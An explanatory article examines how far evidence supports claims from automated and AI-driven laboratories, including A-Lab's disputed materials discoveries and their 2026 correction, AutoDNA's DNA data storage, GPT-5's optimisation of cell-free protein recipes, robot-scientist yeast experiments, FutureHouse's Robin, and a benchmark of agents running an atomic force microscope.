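In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions in the unit cell. A disordered crystal still has a regular framework, but two or more elements share a set of positions at random. Crystallographers describe a shared position by the probability of finding each element there, for example 75% magnesium and 25% nickel.

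The calculations behind the Materials Project need whole atoms, so the database contains only ordered structures. A disordered material that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear there as an ordered compound that nobody has made. Leeman and colleagues found that this had happened with many of A-Lab's targets. The match can be hard to see from the formulas. For example, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ has the same composition as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, a known relative of the pigment Naples yellow, but with every number doubled.

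Ordering can change the diffraction pattern by adding peaks. In simple cases, the height of an added peak is proportional to

(f_A − f_B)²

where f_A and f_B are how strongly the two elements scatter X-rays. This depends mainly on the number of electrons. Nickel has 28 and magnesium has 12, so the squared difference is 256. Antimony has 51 and tin has 50, so it is 1. Powder XRD can therefore detect ordering of magnesium and nickel fairly easily, but ordering of tin and antimony is almost invisible. Leeman and colleagues calculated the patterns of the ordered and disordered tin compounds and found them almost identical. A perfect fit to the ordered structure would then be almost no evidence for the ordering, because the disordered structure would fit equally well.

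Sometimes the necessary peak lies outside the scan's range. The main sign of ordering in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would be a peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

Even a peak inside the scan can have little effect on the overall fit. Suppose a fit has an R_wp of 10%, and 1% of the squared mismatch comes from one small peak that would settle whether the crystal is ordered. Correcting the fit at that peak would lower R_wp only to 9.95%. A program that uses only R_wp would score the two fits almost equally, even though a crystallographer would check that peak first.

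A more complicated structure has more parameters to adjust, so it can fit a pattern more closely even when it is wrong. Researchers who claim to have made a new compound therefore have to show that it explains the data better than the unreacted starting powders and the known compounds that could have formed from them. For the target Ba₂ZrSnO₆, A-Lab's fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues got a much better fit with four known substances, two of which were starting materials.

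### Four errors in 36 compounds

Leeman and colleagues looked at 36 compounds that the 2023 article had classed as full successes and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them. Many had more than one.

| Error | Number of compounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | 18 | The fit for KMn₃O₆ missed some major peaks |
| Structure file changed from the prediction | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ was ordered in the prediction and disordered in the fit |
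| No evidence for the predicted ordering | 24 | A known disordered compound and a little nickel oxide could explain the pattern for MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| Compound already reported | 3 | Other researchers had published Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ in 2022 |

The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which they were convinced A-Lab had made. They also accepted that A-Lab had probably made MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, although both fits were poor. All three materials had already been reported, so they concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

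Their own analysis was limited because they did not have the original data files and had to reconstruct the measurements from the published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data. They also fitted only some of the patterns. For many of the phosphates, they only matched the peaks to known compounds, and they said their fits were not definitive.

Showing that known compounds could explain a pattern doesn't prove that the sample contained them. For MgTi₂NiO₆, the ordered and disordered structures would produce peaks so similar in height that the scan can't distinguish them. The critique is very strong evidence that the 2023 article did not demonstrate any new materials, and weaker evidence that none of the samples contained one. Because the article claimed discoveries, it needed to rule out the known alternatives.

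### Testing the structure of Mg₃NiO₄

Mg₃NiO₄ is the clearest case in which a measurement supports one part of a claim about a material's identity and contradicts another. A-Lab made it with human help. Its robots heated magnesium oxide and nickel oxide to 1,000 °C without success, and people then reground the product and heated it again for four hours.

Both starting oxides have the same structure as table salt, with a cubic unit cell. The side of the cube is 4.214 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide. When two such oxides mix, the length usually changes in proportion to the composition, a rule called Vegard's law. If x is the share of the metal atoms that are nickel, then

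a = (1 − x) × 4.214 + x × 4.172

Mg₃NiO₄ has one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, so x is 0.25 and the length should be about 4.203 Å. The structure file from the 2023 article gives 4.203 Å. The match is good evidence that the two metals had mixed in the intended ratio, especially since the starting powders also had a 3:1 ratio. But the length is an indirect measurement of composition, and an error of 0.001 Å would change the estimated share of nickel by about 2.4 percentage points.

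The length can't show whether the metals are ordered. In the predicted structure, nickel sits at the corners of the cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. If someone cuts the crystal into layers parallel to a face, the metal in every second layer is half nickel and half magnesium, while the layers between contain only magnesium. Layers of the same kind are 4.203 Å apart. With the X-rays from a copper source, which have a wavelength of 1.541 Å, Bragg's law gives

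sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183

so there should be a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. In a disordered crystal, all the layers have the same average composition. Reflections from neighbouring layers then cancel at this angle and the peak disappears.

Leeman and colleagues found no peak near 21° in A-Lab's pattern for Mg₃NiO₄. A well-ordered sample should have shown one, because nickel and magnesium scatter X-rays so differently. The sample therefore appears to be a disordered mixture of nickel and magnesium oxides, a type of material chemists have studied for many years. The supplement to the corrected article lists a 1992 report of this composition. A-Lab's data support the Mg₃NiO₄ composition but not the structure the Materials Project predicted.

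A rough calculation shows why the furnace would favour disorder. The predicted stability applies at absolute zero, while at high temperatures random arrangements gain an advantage because there are so many of them. Half of the atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are metals, so completely random mixing changes the free energy per atom by

½kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C and x = 0.25, this is −31 meV. Szymanski and colleagues calculated that forming the ordered compound from the two oxides would release only 11 meV per atom. If a random mixture has about the same energy as the separate oxides, disordering costs about 11 meV per atom and gains 31. The ordered compound might still form at a lower temperature, although atoms also move more slowly there. Leeman and colleagues agree that someone might make it by another route.

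Ordering affects how some oxides conduct electricity, respond to magnets and speed up reactions, so properties calculated for the ordered crystal may not apply to the synthesized powder.

### The replies and the 2026 correction

Leeman and colleagues quote an early reply from the group of Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab project. The group conceded that A-Lab did not match human standards, but said it offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". Leeman and colleagues answered that the data did not provide this proof.

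In *Author Correction*, published on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they refitted the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the new analysis. They confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive from XRD alone. They also removed a target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%.

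Leeman and colleagues' critique and the correction both give a total of 36 compounds, but the two sets differ. The 2023 count of 41 consisted of 34 targets that made up more than half of a product and seven that made up less. Leeman and colleagues took the 34 and added two compounds that had needed human help, Mg₃NiO₄ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂. The corrected total is the original 41 minus the removed target and four inconclusive ones. It excludes the two compounds made with human help and must include at least three of the seven low-purity products. Subtracting the critics' 35 faulty cases from the corrected total would therefore be wrong. The summary line in PubMed Central's copy of the corrected article still reports 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

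In the new analysis, Szymanski and colleagues checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern without the target. They report that in all 36 cases they got a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. The critics had asked for this kind of comparison. However, the corrected article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same overall composition and crystal framework. For many compounds, the critics' alternative explanation was such a disordered version, which now counts as the target.

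| Objection | What the correction does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fits | Provides new fits made by hand and checked by reviewers | Four targets are inconclusive, and the new fits use the original scans |
| Changed structure files | States in the main text that partly disordered versions count | Making a disordered version does not confirm the predicted structure |
| No evidence for ordering | Allows a success without ordering | XRD cannot detect the ordering in some of the targets |
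| Compounds already reported | Drops the claim of novelty and points to earlier reports | How many of the targets, if any, were new to science |

The correction therefore answers the objection about novelty and much of the objection about poor fits. It resolves the objection about ordering mainly by weakening the claim. The weaker claim is reasonable for a laboratory that wants to know whether it can combine certain elements in a certain framework, but it is much less useful for someone who wants to know whether the Materials Project predicted the right crystal.

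Two other criticisms from Leeman and colleagues remain. They wanted direct measurements of the elements in each new compound, but the new analysis estimates some compositions from the size of the unit cell, as in the Mg₃NiO₄ example. They also considered a product too impure to count as a success if the target made up only a little over half of it. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many of their samples contain prominent by-products, and suggest that longer heating and regrinding would help.

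If the new analysis is right, A-Lab's software was correct in at least 90% of the successes it reported, under a rule that accepts disorder. Szymanski and colleagues say that the software usually identifies the most abundant compound in a mixture but may not identify everything in it. That may be enough for choosing the next recipe, since a wrong choice only means running another experiment, but it is not enough for announcing a new compound. Leeman and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the correction.

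### New to the platform or new to science

In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues write that "novel" was meant to indicate materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This fits only part of the original text. In 2023 they wrote that all the targets were absent from the data used to train the recipe models, but in the same sentence they added that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. That claim about the scientific literature was wrong for many of the targets.

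The corrected supplement contains a long table of earlier reports of the same or related materials. It lists them for 44 of the 57 targets and finds none for the other 13. The two groups had very different outcomes:

| Earlier report of the same or a related material | Made or inconclusive | Not made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| No | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The "made" column includes the two compounds that needed human help. Of the targets with an earlier report, 86% were made or inconclusive, compared with 31% of those without one. A-Lab seems to have succeeded mostly where other chemists had already shown that the compound, or something close to it, could exist. Part of the gap may arise because the team had more reason to search for earlier reports of compounds it claimed to have made. But Szymanski and colleagues also found that recipes borrowed from very similar materials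 were more likely to work, which supports the link between success and earlier work.

The four compounds without an earlier report, CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, are the best candidates for being new to science. The evidence for their identity in 2023 was poor. Leeman and colleagues considered the fits for the last three too poor to be evidence of anything, and pointed out that the predicted pattern for CaNi(PO₃)₄ is nearly the same as that of a known compound without calcium. Even if the new fits are better, measuring the elements in these four samples would be a much stronger test than another fit to the same scans.

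### A-Lab as an "experimental oracle"

Szymanski and colleagues describe A-Lab as an "experimental oracle" that can validate predictions from databases such as the Materials Project. The idea is attractive because there are far more predicted compounds than people could make by hand. How well A-Lab can validate a prediction depends on what a success or failure there shows about it.

If a disordered product counts as a success, that success only partly confirms the prediction. The calculation gave the energy of an ordered crystal, and making a disordered one doesn't show that this energy was right. The overall success rate is also weak evidence that the calculations can pick out compounds that chemists can make, because all the targets were predicted to be stable or nearly stable, with no comparison group of less promising ones. Within the narrow range A-Lab tested, the team saw no clear link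 between a target's decomposition energy and whether A-Lab made it. A better test would include targets with much worse predicted stability and check whether the laboratory failed on them more often.

A-Lab's failures are even harder to interpret, because they show only that its recipes didn't work under the conditions it tried. Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of the 17 failures to slow reactions. When people changed the treatment of these 11 targets, two formed: Mg₃NiO₄ after regrinding, and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ after heating to 1,100 °C instead of 1,000 °C.

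The team blames three other failures on the calculations. In one case, the database wrongly predicted that LaMnO₃, which chemists have made many times, was highly unstable. This error made a competing target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable when it probably wasn't. All of A-Lab's attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, which helped expose the error in the database.

The explanation for YbMoO₄ is less convincing. Szymanski and colleagues think a better calculation would show it is unstable, but their supplement lists an earlier report of the compound. An unstable compound can sometimes form and last for a long time, so the calculation and the report could both be right. The team also calculates that the success rate would rise to 70% if it counted the two compounds made with human help and left out the three targets with faulty calculations. That figure is a poor guide to how A-Lab would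 do on new targets, because nobody would know in advance which calculations were faulty.

The mechanism claims come from ARROWS³, which is based on the assumption that solids usually react two at a time. Some samples are heated at lower temperatures to identify the intermediate compounds that form, and ARROWS³ then avoids intermediates that leave little energy to drive the last step. The team's main example is CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that the critics found convincing. Szymanski and colleagues report that the first four recipes gave glassy samples at 1,100 °C and two intermediates at 800 °C. Turning those intermediates into the target would release only 8 meV per atom. Another recipe formed a different intermediate at 900 °C, from which the last step would release 77 meV per atom. At 1,000 °C, this recipe gave a product that was 75% target.

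The diffraction data support the claim that the two routes passed through different intermediates, although the successful recipe also produced peaks at 800 °C that matched no known compound. The energies come from calculations. The supplement describes no test of the other recipes at 1,000 °C, so the successful recipe may have benefited from the temperature as well as from its intermediate. Heating one of the other mixtures to 1,000 °C would help separate the two effects, and A-Lab could do it with one extra sample.

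## Biological experiments run or planned by AI

A-Lab had no pure samples of its targets to compare its powders with, but some biological experiments do have a reference. For example, a laboratory that writes a known message into DNA can read it back and compare the two letter by letter. At the other extreme, a laboratory might measure how cells in a dish respond to a drug when the real question is whether the drug would save someone's sight.

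### A message stored in DNA

AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where a team of AI agents designs and runs DNA experiments from a typed request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first described it in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026.

IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* describes AutoDNA, in which different agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write the code, analyse the results and revise the plan. The agents use each instrument through "atomic services", which pair a plain-language description of a function with a standard way to call it in code. Scheduling software checks the programs, tracks what each instrument is doing and decides which experiment can use it next. Robotic arms carry samples between more than 20 types of equipment.

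According to the news site Freedom Bunker's account of the *Nature* paper, AutoDNA matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes and ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster. It also stored digital data in DNA and recovered it exactly, and identified a known cancer mutation.

The storage experiment has the most direct readout. Software translates a file into a sequence of DNA's four letters, A, C, G and T. The laboratory makes DNA with that sequence, stores it and later sequences it, and software translates the letters back into a file. Nakamura (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the whole process took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without errors.

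In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored the sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change" in DNA. The sentence has 46 characters, or 368 bits at 8 bits each. One DNA letter can carry 2 bits, so the sentence needs at least 184 letters. A random sequence of that length would decode to this sentence about once in 10¹¹¹ tries, so luck can't explain a correct result. Comparing the decoded message with the original also tests the execution, reading and identity claims, because a serious failure at any stage would have garbled the message.

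Smaller failures can still go unnoticed, because DNA storage normally relies on redundancy, such as many copies of each strand. If a sequencer misread 1% of letters at random, a single reading of 184 letters would be error-free only 16% of the time. If software took the majority vote of 11 independent readings at every position, the chance of any error in the message would fall below one in ten million. Exact recovery therefore shows that the errors were few enough to correct, but improving the synthesis would require the error rates from before the correction.

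The match also can't show how much the agents did without help. According to Nakamura, people still restocked reagents and maintained the machines, and the demonstration covered particular experiments on equipment that was already set up. The team has published its code, sequencing data and agent outputs, so outsiders can translate the raw sequences and check whether the message came from the DNA.

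The cancer test also had a known answer, because a clinic had already detected the mutation, KRAS G13D. This mutation changes one building block of a protein that helps control cell growth. AutoDNA found it again, which shows that it can detect this mutation when it is present. The team would need to test many samples without a mutation to learn how often AutoDNA reports one that isn't there. That rate matters because false positives can outnumber true positives when a condition is rare.

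### A cheaper way to make protein

In cell-free protein synthesis, researchers break open bacteria and use the liquid inside, called lysate, to make protein in a tube. The lysate contains the machinery that builds proteins. Researchers add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The best recipe is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another.

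In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had found recipes that made protein more cheaply. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston ran them and sent back the results. Each plate tested 78 recipes, with four wells per recipe, alongside positive and negative controls. The six rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 recipes. The report also gives larger totals of over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, without explaining the difference.

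The test protein glows green, so a detector could measure how much of it each well had made. Every plate also held purified protein at 15 known concentrations, which let the software convert brightness into grams per litre. This readout is close to the question, because the aim was to minimise

cost per gram = (cost per litre of reaction) / (grams of protein per litre)

In its early notebook entries, GPT-5 criticised the spread between identical wells, which was over 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the robot could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical spread fell to 17%. When four wells are averaged, this cuts the random error from about 20% to 8.5%.

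Validation software checked each design before it ran, and only two of the 480 plates had basic flaws. In one, GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Of the ingredients it had chosen, only glucose and ribose reached the wells, and no protein formed. The software had accepted the plate because its instructions were valid.

### Where the 40% came from

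The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 per gram, about 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, which came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. It produced 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than the Stanford recipe's 2.39. Its cost per litre must therefore have been about $1,283, 23% less than the Stanford recipe's $1,676. The higher yield and the lower cost per litre contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram.

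Lysate and DNA accounted for over 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe. The new recipe contained 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 nanomoles of DNA per litre instead of 8.7. Smith and colleagues write that all reactions used these lower amounts unless otherwise noted, so the amounts were mostly fixed, and GPT-5 didn't have to discover them. The report also says that the cost of all the other ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram. If the $26 refers to the cheapest recipe, those ingredients account for only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre, and the lysate and DNA account for the rest.

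GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that would make a lot of protein with less lysate and DNA, and the best recipes did this. But its contribution is hard to separate from other improvements. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. In the fourth round, GPT-5 also gained internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the Stanford preprint. Performance jumped in that round, and any of these changes could have contributed.

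The comparison with Stanford has a similar weakness because it uses published figures for the Stanford recipe. Lysates differ between laboratories and batches, so part of the 27% gain could come from Ginkgo's lysate. The cost calculation would not reveal this because it uses the same lysate price for both laboratories. A fairer test would run both recipes with the same lysate and DNA in the same kind of tube.

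Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. His opinion carries some weight because GPT-5 beat his laboratory's recipe. All the study's authors were current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded it.

The container also affected the yield. The robots searched for recipes in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand. Reactions in the tubes have about five times as much surface area per unit of volume, which probably gives them more oxygen. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but 0.29 in plates, where the Stanford recipe made roughly 0.25. Another recipe made just as much in tubes and 0.72 in plates. A search based only on the plate results could have missed the cheapest recipe. Its lead over the next two,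 which cost $425 and $430 per gram, is too small to trust because variation between the four tubes adds an uncertainty of about $21.

The team tested one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and a more specific test detected nine. A recipe that makes a lot of green protein is therefore a reasonable starting point for other proteins, but it may need changes for each one.

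GPT-5 also looked for patterns in the results. In the last round, the median output was 0.253 grams per litre for recipes with spermidine, a small molecule found in cells, and 0.131 for recipes without it. The uncertainty in both medians is only a few per cent. But GPT-5 chose which recipes would contain spermidine, and those recipes may have had other advantages, such as better control of acidity. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising genetic material and the machinery that builds proteins. Smith and colleagues call its explanations plausible but say they need further experiments. The simplest would be to run the same recipe with and without spermidine.

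### Adam's growth tests

An agent can find a cheaper recipe without knowing why it works, but Adam, a robot scientist from the 2000s, was built to answer questions about causes. It tried to work out what particular yeast genes do, and *The automation of science* (King et al., 2009) reported its results.

Yeast needs enzymes to make many of the substances it lives on, and each enzyme is encoded by at least one gene. To test whether a certain gene encodes an enzyme that makes substance M, Adam can grow a strain that lacks the gene and compare it with normal yeast. If the gene does encode such an enzyme, the strain may grow poorly, and adding M to its food should help it more than it helps normal yeast.

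Growth is easy to measure, because a denser culture blocks more light, but it is only indirect evidence of what a gene does. A strain might grow poorly because the missing gene helps the cell absorb M rather than make it. It might also grow well even though the hypothesis is correct, because a second gene can do the same job. To test the hypothesis more directly, a biologist can isolate the protein the gene encodes and check whether it makes M.

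Ding and colleagues credit Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. According to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, people later confirmed Adam's conclusions in experiments done by hand. Ding and colleagues also note that Robot Scientist systems recorded their hypotheses in a form that software could read, so that others could trace each claim to its origin.

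### Nine hypotheses about yeast

King also helped build a newer system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, which uses the robots of Adam's successor, Eve. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system finds and tests hypotheses about how nutrients affect yeast under stress.

The system started with a database of about 60,000 relations, such as which strains tolerate a chemical poorly. It used inductive logic programming to derive 735 general rules from them. A statistical model then linked the rules to measured amino acid levels in 4,678 strains that each lacked one gene, producing 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

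For example, the model linked poor tolerance of lithium to low levels of the amino acid arginine. This link alone can't show whether low arginine makes cells sensitive to lithium, so the system proposed adding arginine to see whether the cells tolerated lithium better. The language model GPT-4o designed the experiments and turned them into machine-readable plans. People checked the plans for safety, prepared stock solutions and sometimes moved plates between machines.

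Brunnsåker and colleagues report on nine hypotheses. Seven were first-round predictions about five amino acids, one followed from an earlier result, and the system assessed the last with data it already had. Each laboratory test combined a nutrient with a source of stress, such as a toxic chemical, and measured growth over 20 hours. The analysis can be written as

ln G = a + b·S + c·x + d·S·x

Here G is the total growth, S is 1 with the stress and 0 without it, and x is the nutrient's concentration. The terms b and c describe the separate effects of the stress and the nutrient. The last term, d, is the interaction, which shows whether the nutrient has a different effect on stressed cells.

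In the first test, caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%, and each millimole per litre (mM) of arginine alone reduced it by 2.5%. If the two acted independently, cells with caffeine and 5 mM of arginine would reach about 41% of normal growth. The measured interaction reduced growth by a further 19.0% per mM, which lowers that to about 14%.

Adding almost any amino acid can change how yeast grows, so every test also had a negative control, usually another amino acid that the model did not link to the stress. The table compares the interactions at the control's dose. The figures for the test nutrients are calculated from the reported effects per mM.

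| Nutrient and stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Interaction of nutrient | Interaction of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | −65% at 5 mM | Alanine, −32% |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | −38% at 10 mM | Alanine, +46% |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | +148% at 10 mM | Alanine, +486% |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | −36% at 10 mM | Leucine, −37% |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | +135% at 10 mM | Valine, +23% |
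| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little effect | Alanine, −16% at 5 mM |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little effect | Alanine, −39% at 20 mM |

Five of the seven nutrients had a clear interaction, but only two of the five went in the predicted direction. Guessing would do about as well, although five results are too few to judge the method. The controls also changed how some of the results should be read. For example, the leucine control had the same effect as glutamine on cells under acid stress, so the cause is probably something more general about adding amino acids than a specific effect of glutamine.

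The system also measured whether each nutrient built up inside the cells, because the hypotheses were about levels there. Arginine built up in the caffeine test, so that test was the only one of the seven to pass every check. In the spermine test, the growth prediction was correct, which alone would have appeared to support the original explanation, but glutamate did not build up. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that a substance the cells make from glutamate may be responsible.

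Other explanations remain untested. Caffeine blocks TORC1, a group of proteins that helps yeast adjust its growth to the available nutrients, and arginine is closely linked to TORC1's activity. Brunnsåker and colleagues think this shared link to TORC1 probably explains the interaction between caffeine and arginine. One way to check would be to repeat the test in yeast with a form of TORC1 that caffeine can't block.

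### What a 7% rescue means

After the formic acid test, the system looked for substances in the cells that could predict how well the cells grew. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. In a new experiment, aminoadipate and formic acid had a positive interaction of 7% per mM. The article calls this a partial rescue and the first demonstration that aminoadipate gives yeast resistance to formic acid.

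The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that growth improved by about 7% for each additional mM of aminoadipate. But the 7% is only the interaction between aminoadipate and stress. The change in the stressed cells' growth also depends on the effect of aminoadipate alone. Since aminoadipate alone was highly toxic, the stressed cells may have grown less with it than without it.

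Suppose that formic acid alone leaves 20% of normal growth and aminoadipate alone leaves 30%. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave 6%. If the measured figure is 10%, the interaction is +67%, even though adding aminoadipate halved the growth of cells already exposed to formic acid. Such a result can arise because cells that have nearly stopped growing can't slow down much further. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that this saturation may have affected their result.

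Under the hypothesis, aminoadipate would also build up inside the cells, but the article's summary table records a decrease. The table is inconsistent with the text on some of the other experiments, so the recorded decrease may be an error. If it is correct, the experiment supports an interaction between two toxic substances, but not the proposed reason for it.

The ninth hypothesis was that proline makes yeast more sensitive to formic acid. Proline had been the negative control in the aminoadipate experiment, and the data showed no such effect. Because the system stores failed predictions and controls along with its successes, it could give the hypothesis a low priority without using another plate.

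### Ten cultures on one plate

Cell cultures vary in ways that most chemical reactions don't. Two cultures from the same strain can grow differently because their cells were at different stages of growth or because one well dried out slightly. Biologists therefore distinguish biological replicates, which are separately grown cultures, from technical replicates, which are repeated measurements of the same culture. The Chalmers experiments had about ten biological replicates for each condition.

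Samples handled together also share errors, which biologists call batch effects. Suppose a laboratory grows untreated yeast on Monday and treated yeast on Tuesday, and Tuesday's incubator is slightly warmer. The treated yeast may then grow faster because of the heat, and growing more cultures on each day would not remove this error.

The usual solution is to put treated and untreated samples on the same plate, in mixed positions. In the Chalmers study, each hypothesis had its own plate with its own untreated cultures, so anything that slowed growth equally across a plate cancelled out. The mass spectrometer's sensitivity could also drift over a long run, so the system injected the samples in random order and regularly measured a reference sample that should always give the same result. Software used these reference injections, which made up 336 of the study's 976 injections, to correct for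 drift.

Using the same plate doesn't remove every batch effect. If one day's caffeine solution was slightly too strong, or that day's yeast was unusually sensitive, the interaction with arginine might be larger than normal. All ten cultures would share the error, so only a repeat with fresh solutions and fresh yeast could reveal it.

Batch effects also complicate comparisons between plates in the GPT-5 study. Most reactions ran for 20 hours without shaking, but some ran for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Others ran for 6 hours with shaking, depending on which incubator was free. A recipe could therefore do well partly because of the incubator used. The controls on each plate help detect such differences, and from the fourth round on, GPT-5 received the control results and the actual incubation times.

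### A drug for cells in a dish

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse presented Robin, a system of AI agents that searched for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. In this disease, cells at the back of the eye gradually die, including those of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer that clears away worn-out material from the light-sensing cells beside it. Robin's agents read the literature and proposed that a drug that increased this clearing might treat the disease.

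Robin then suggested drugs to test. People ran the assays on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed what to do next. One drug it suggested was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Cells treated with ripasudil took up more material.

This result supports a claim about cells in a dish. In a follow-up experiment, the cells also had higher activity of the gene ABCA1, which helps move fats out of cells. This could explain the increased uptake, but ripasudil could also have raised the gene's activity and the uptake separately. If the drug still increased uptake in cells without a working ABCA1 gene, the gene would not explain the increase.

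Four other conditions would have to be true for ripasudil to help patients. Enough of the drug would have to reach the cells in the eye, and those cells would have to respond as the cultured cells did. Poor clearing would have to be an important cause of the disease, at a stage when improving it could still help. Any benefit would also have to outweigh the side effects over years of treatment. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being true, a number chosen only for illustration, the drug would have about a 6% chance of helping patients even if the cell result were certain.

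An assay can stand in for a disease only if changing the assay's result also changes what happens to patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

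According to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International, Robin's developers say that its proposals remain hypotheses until they have gone through the usual pre-clinical and clinical tests. The magazine also summarises a commentary by the researcher Elemento, who argues that Robin's hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature, such as how known drugs work. That limits the claim of novelty, but a new use for an existing drug could still be valuable because doctors would already know something about its safety, though mostly in patients with a different disease. To test whether ripasudil slows the loss of sight, a trial would need to compare changes in vision between patients who receive the drug and similar patients who don't.

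## Controlled tests of laboratory agents

A campaign that ends in a cheaper recipe or a recovered message shows that an agent can succeed, but not how often, as Zhu and Cai point out. A system that works 5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single demonstration, and one that works 74% of the time has about the same chance of passing ten in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a system works at least 99% of the time, researchers would need about 300 successes in a row. Controlled tests use a fixed set of tasks, vary the agent or the task, and count the failures.

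### A hundred tasks on an atomic force microscope

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, tested agents on a real instrument. An atomic force microscope moves a sharp tip, mounted on a flexible strip called a cantilever, across a surface. The cantilever bends when the tip meets a bump, and a feedback system raises or lowers the tip to keep the bending constant. These movements give the surface height at each point, and the cantilever's sideways twist gives the friction.

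The tested system, AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant), has a planner that passes work to two agents. One looks up commands in the microscope's documentation, writes Python code and runs it on the instrument. The other improves and analyses the images. If the code fails, the agent gets the error message and can try again, up to 20 times.

The team wrote 100 tasks and classed 56 as basic and 44 as advanced. A basic task might be to change one setting, and an advanced one to take an image and calculate the surface roughness. Only 66 of the tasks required the agent that operates the microscope, and most of the others involved just data analysis. Four language models each attempted every task three times.

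An earlier version of the study, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), explains how answers were marked. A correct answer earned one mark and a partly correct answer earned half a mark. Several researchers read the logs and looked at the microscope's software to check whether the settings and images were right. They also recalculated friction and roughness with a separate program. Recalculating would catch a mistake in the agent's arithmetic, but it would not reveal that an image was distorted.

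| Model | Trials with an error | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Task sent to the wrong agent (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code (32.0%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | Faulty code (32.0%) |

GPT-4o scored 65% overall and GPT-3.5 about 33%. GPT-4o scored 88% on tasks that only required the documentation, 57% on calculations and 33% on image analysis. On tasks that combined documentation with analysis, it scored 23%. All four models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

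Claude's result surprised the researchers because it had consistently beaten the other models on questions about materials science. In the laboratory, it matched GPT-4o only on the documentation tasks. More than half of its errors came from giving a task to the wrong agent, and a subject exam doesn't test the ability to choose the right one. To check whether the way AILA divides its work was the cause, the team also connected Claude to the microscope through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give language models access to tools, and got similar results. With only four models, the study can't show how closely exam scores and laboratory skill are related in general, but one clear reversal shows that an exam can't replace a laboratory test.

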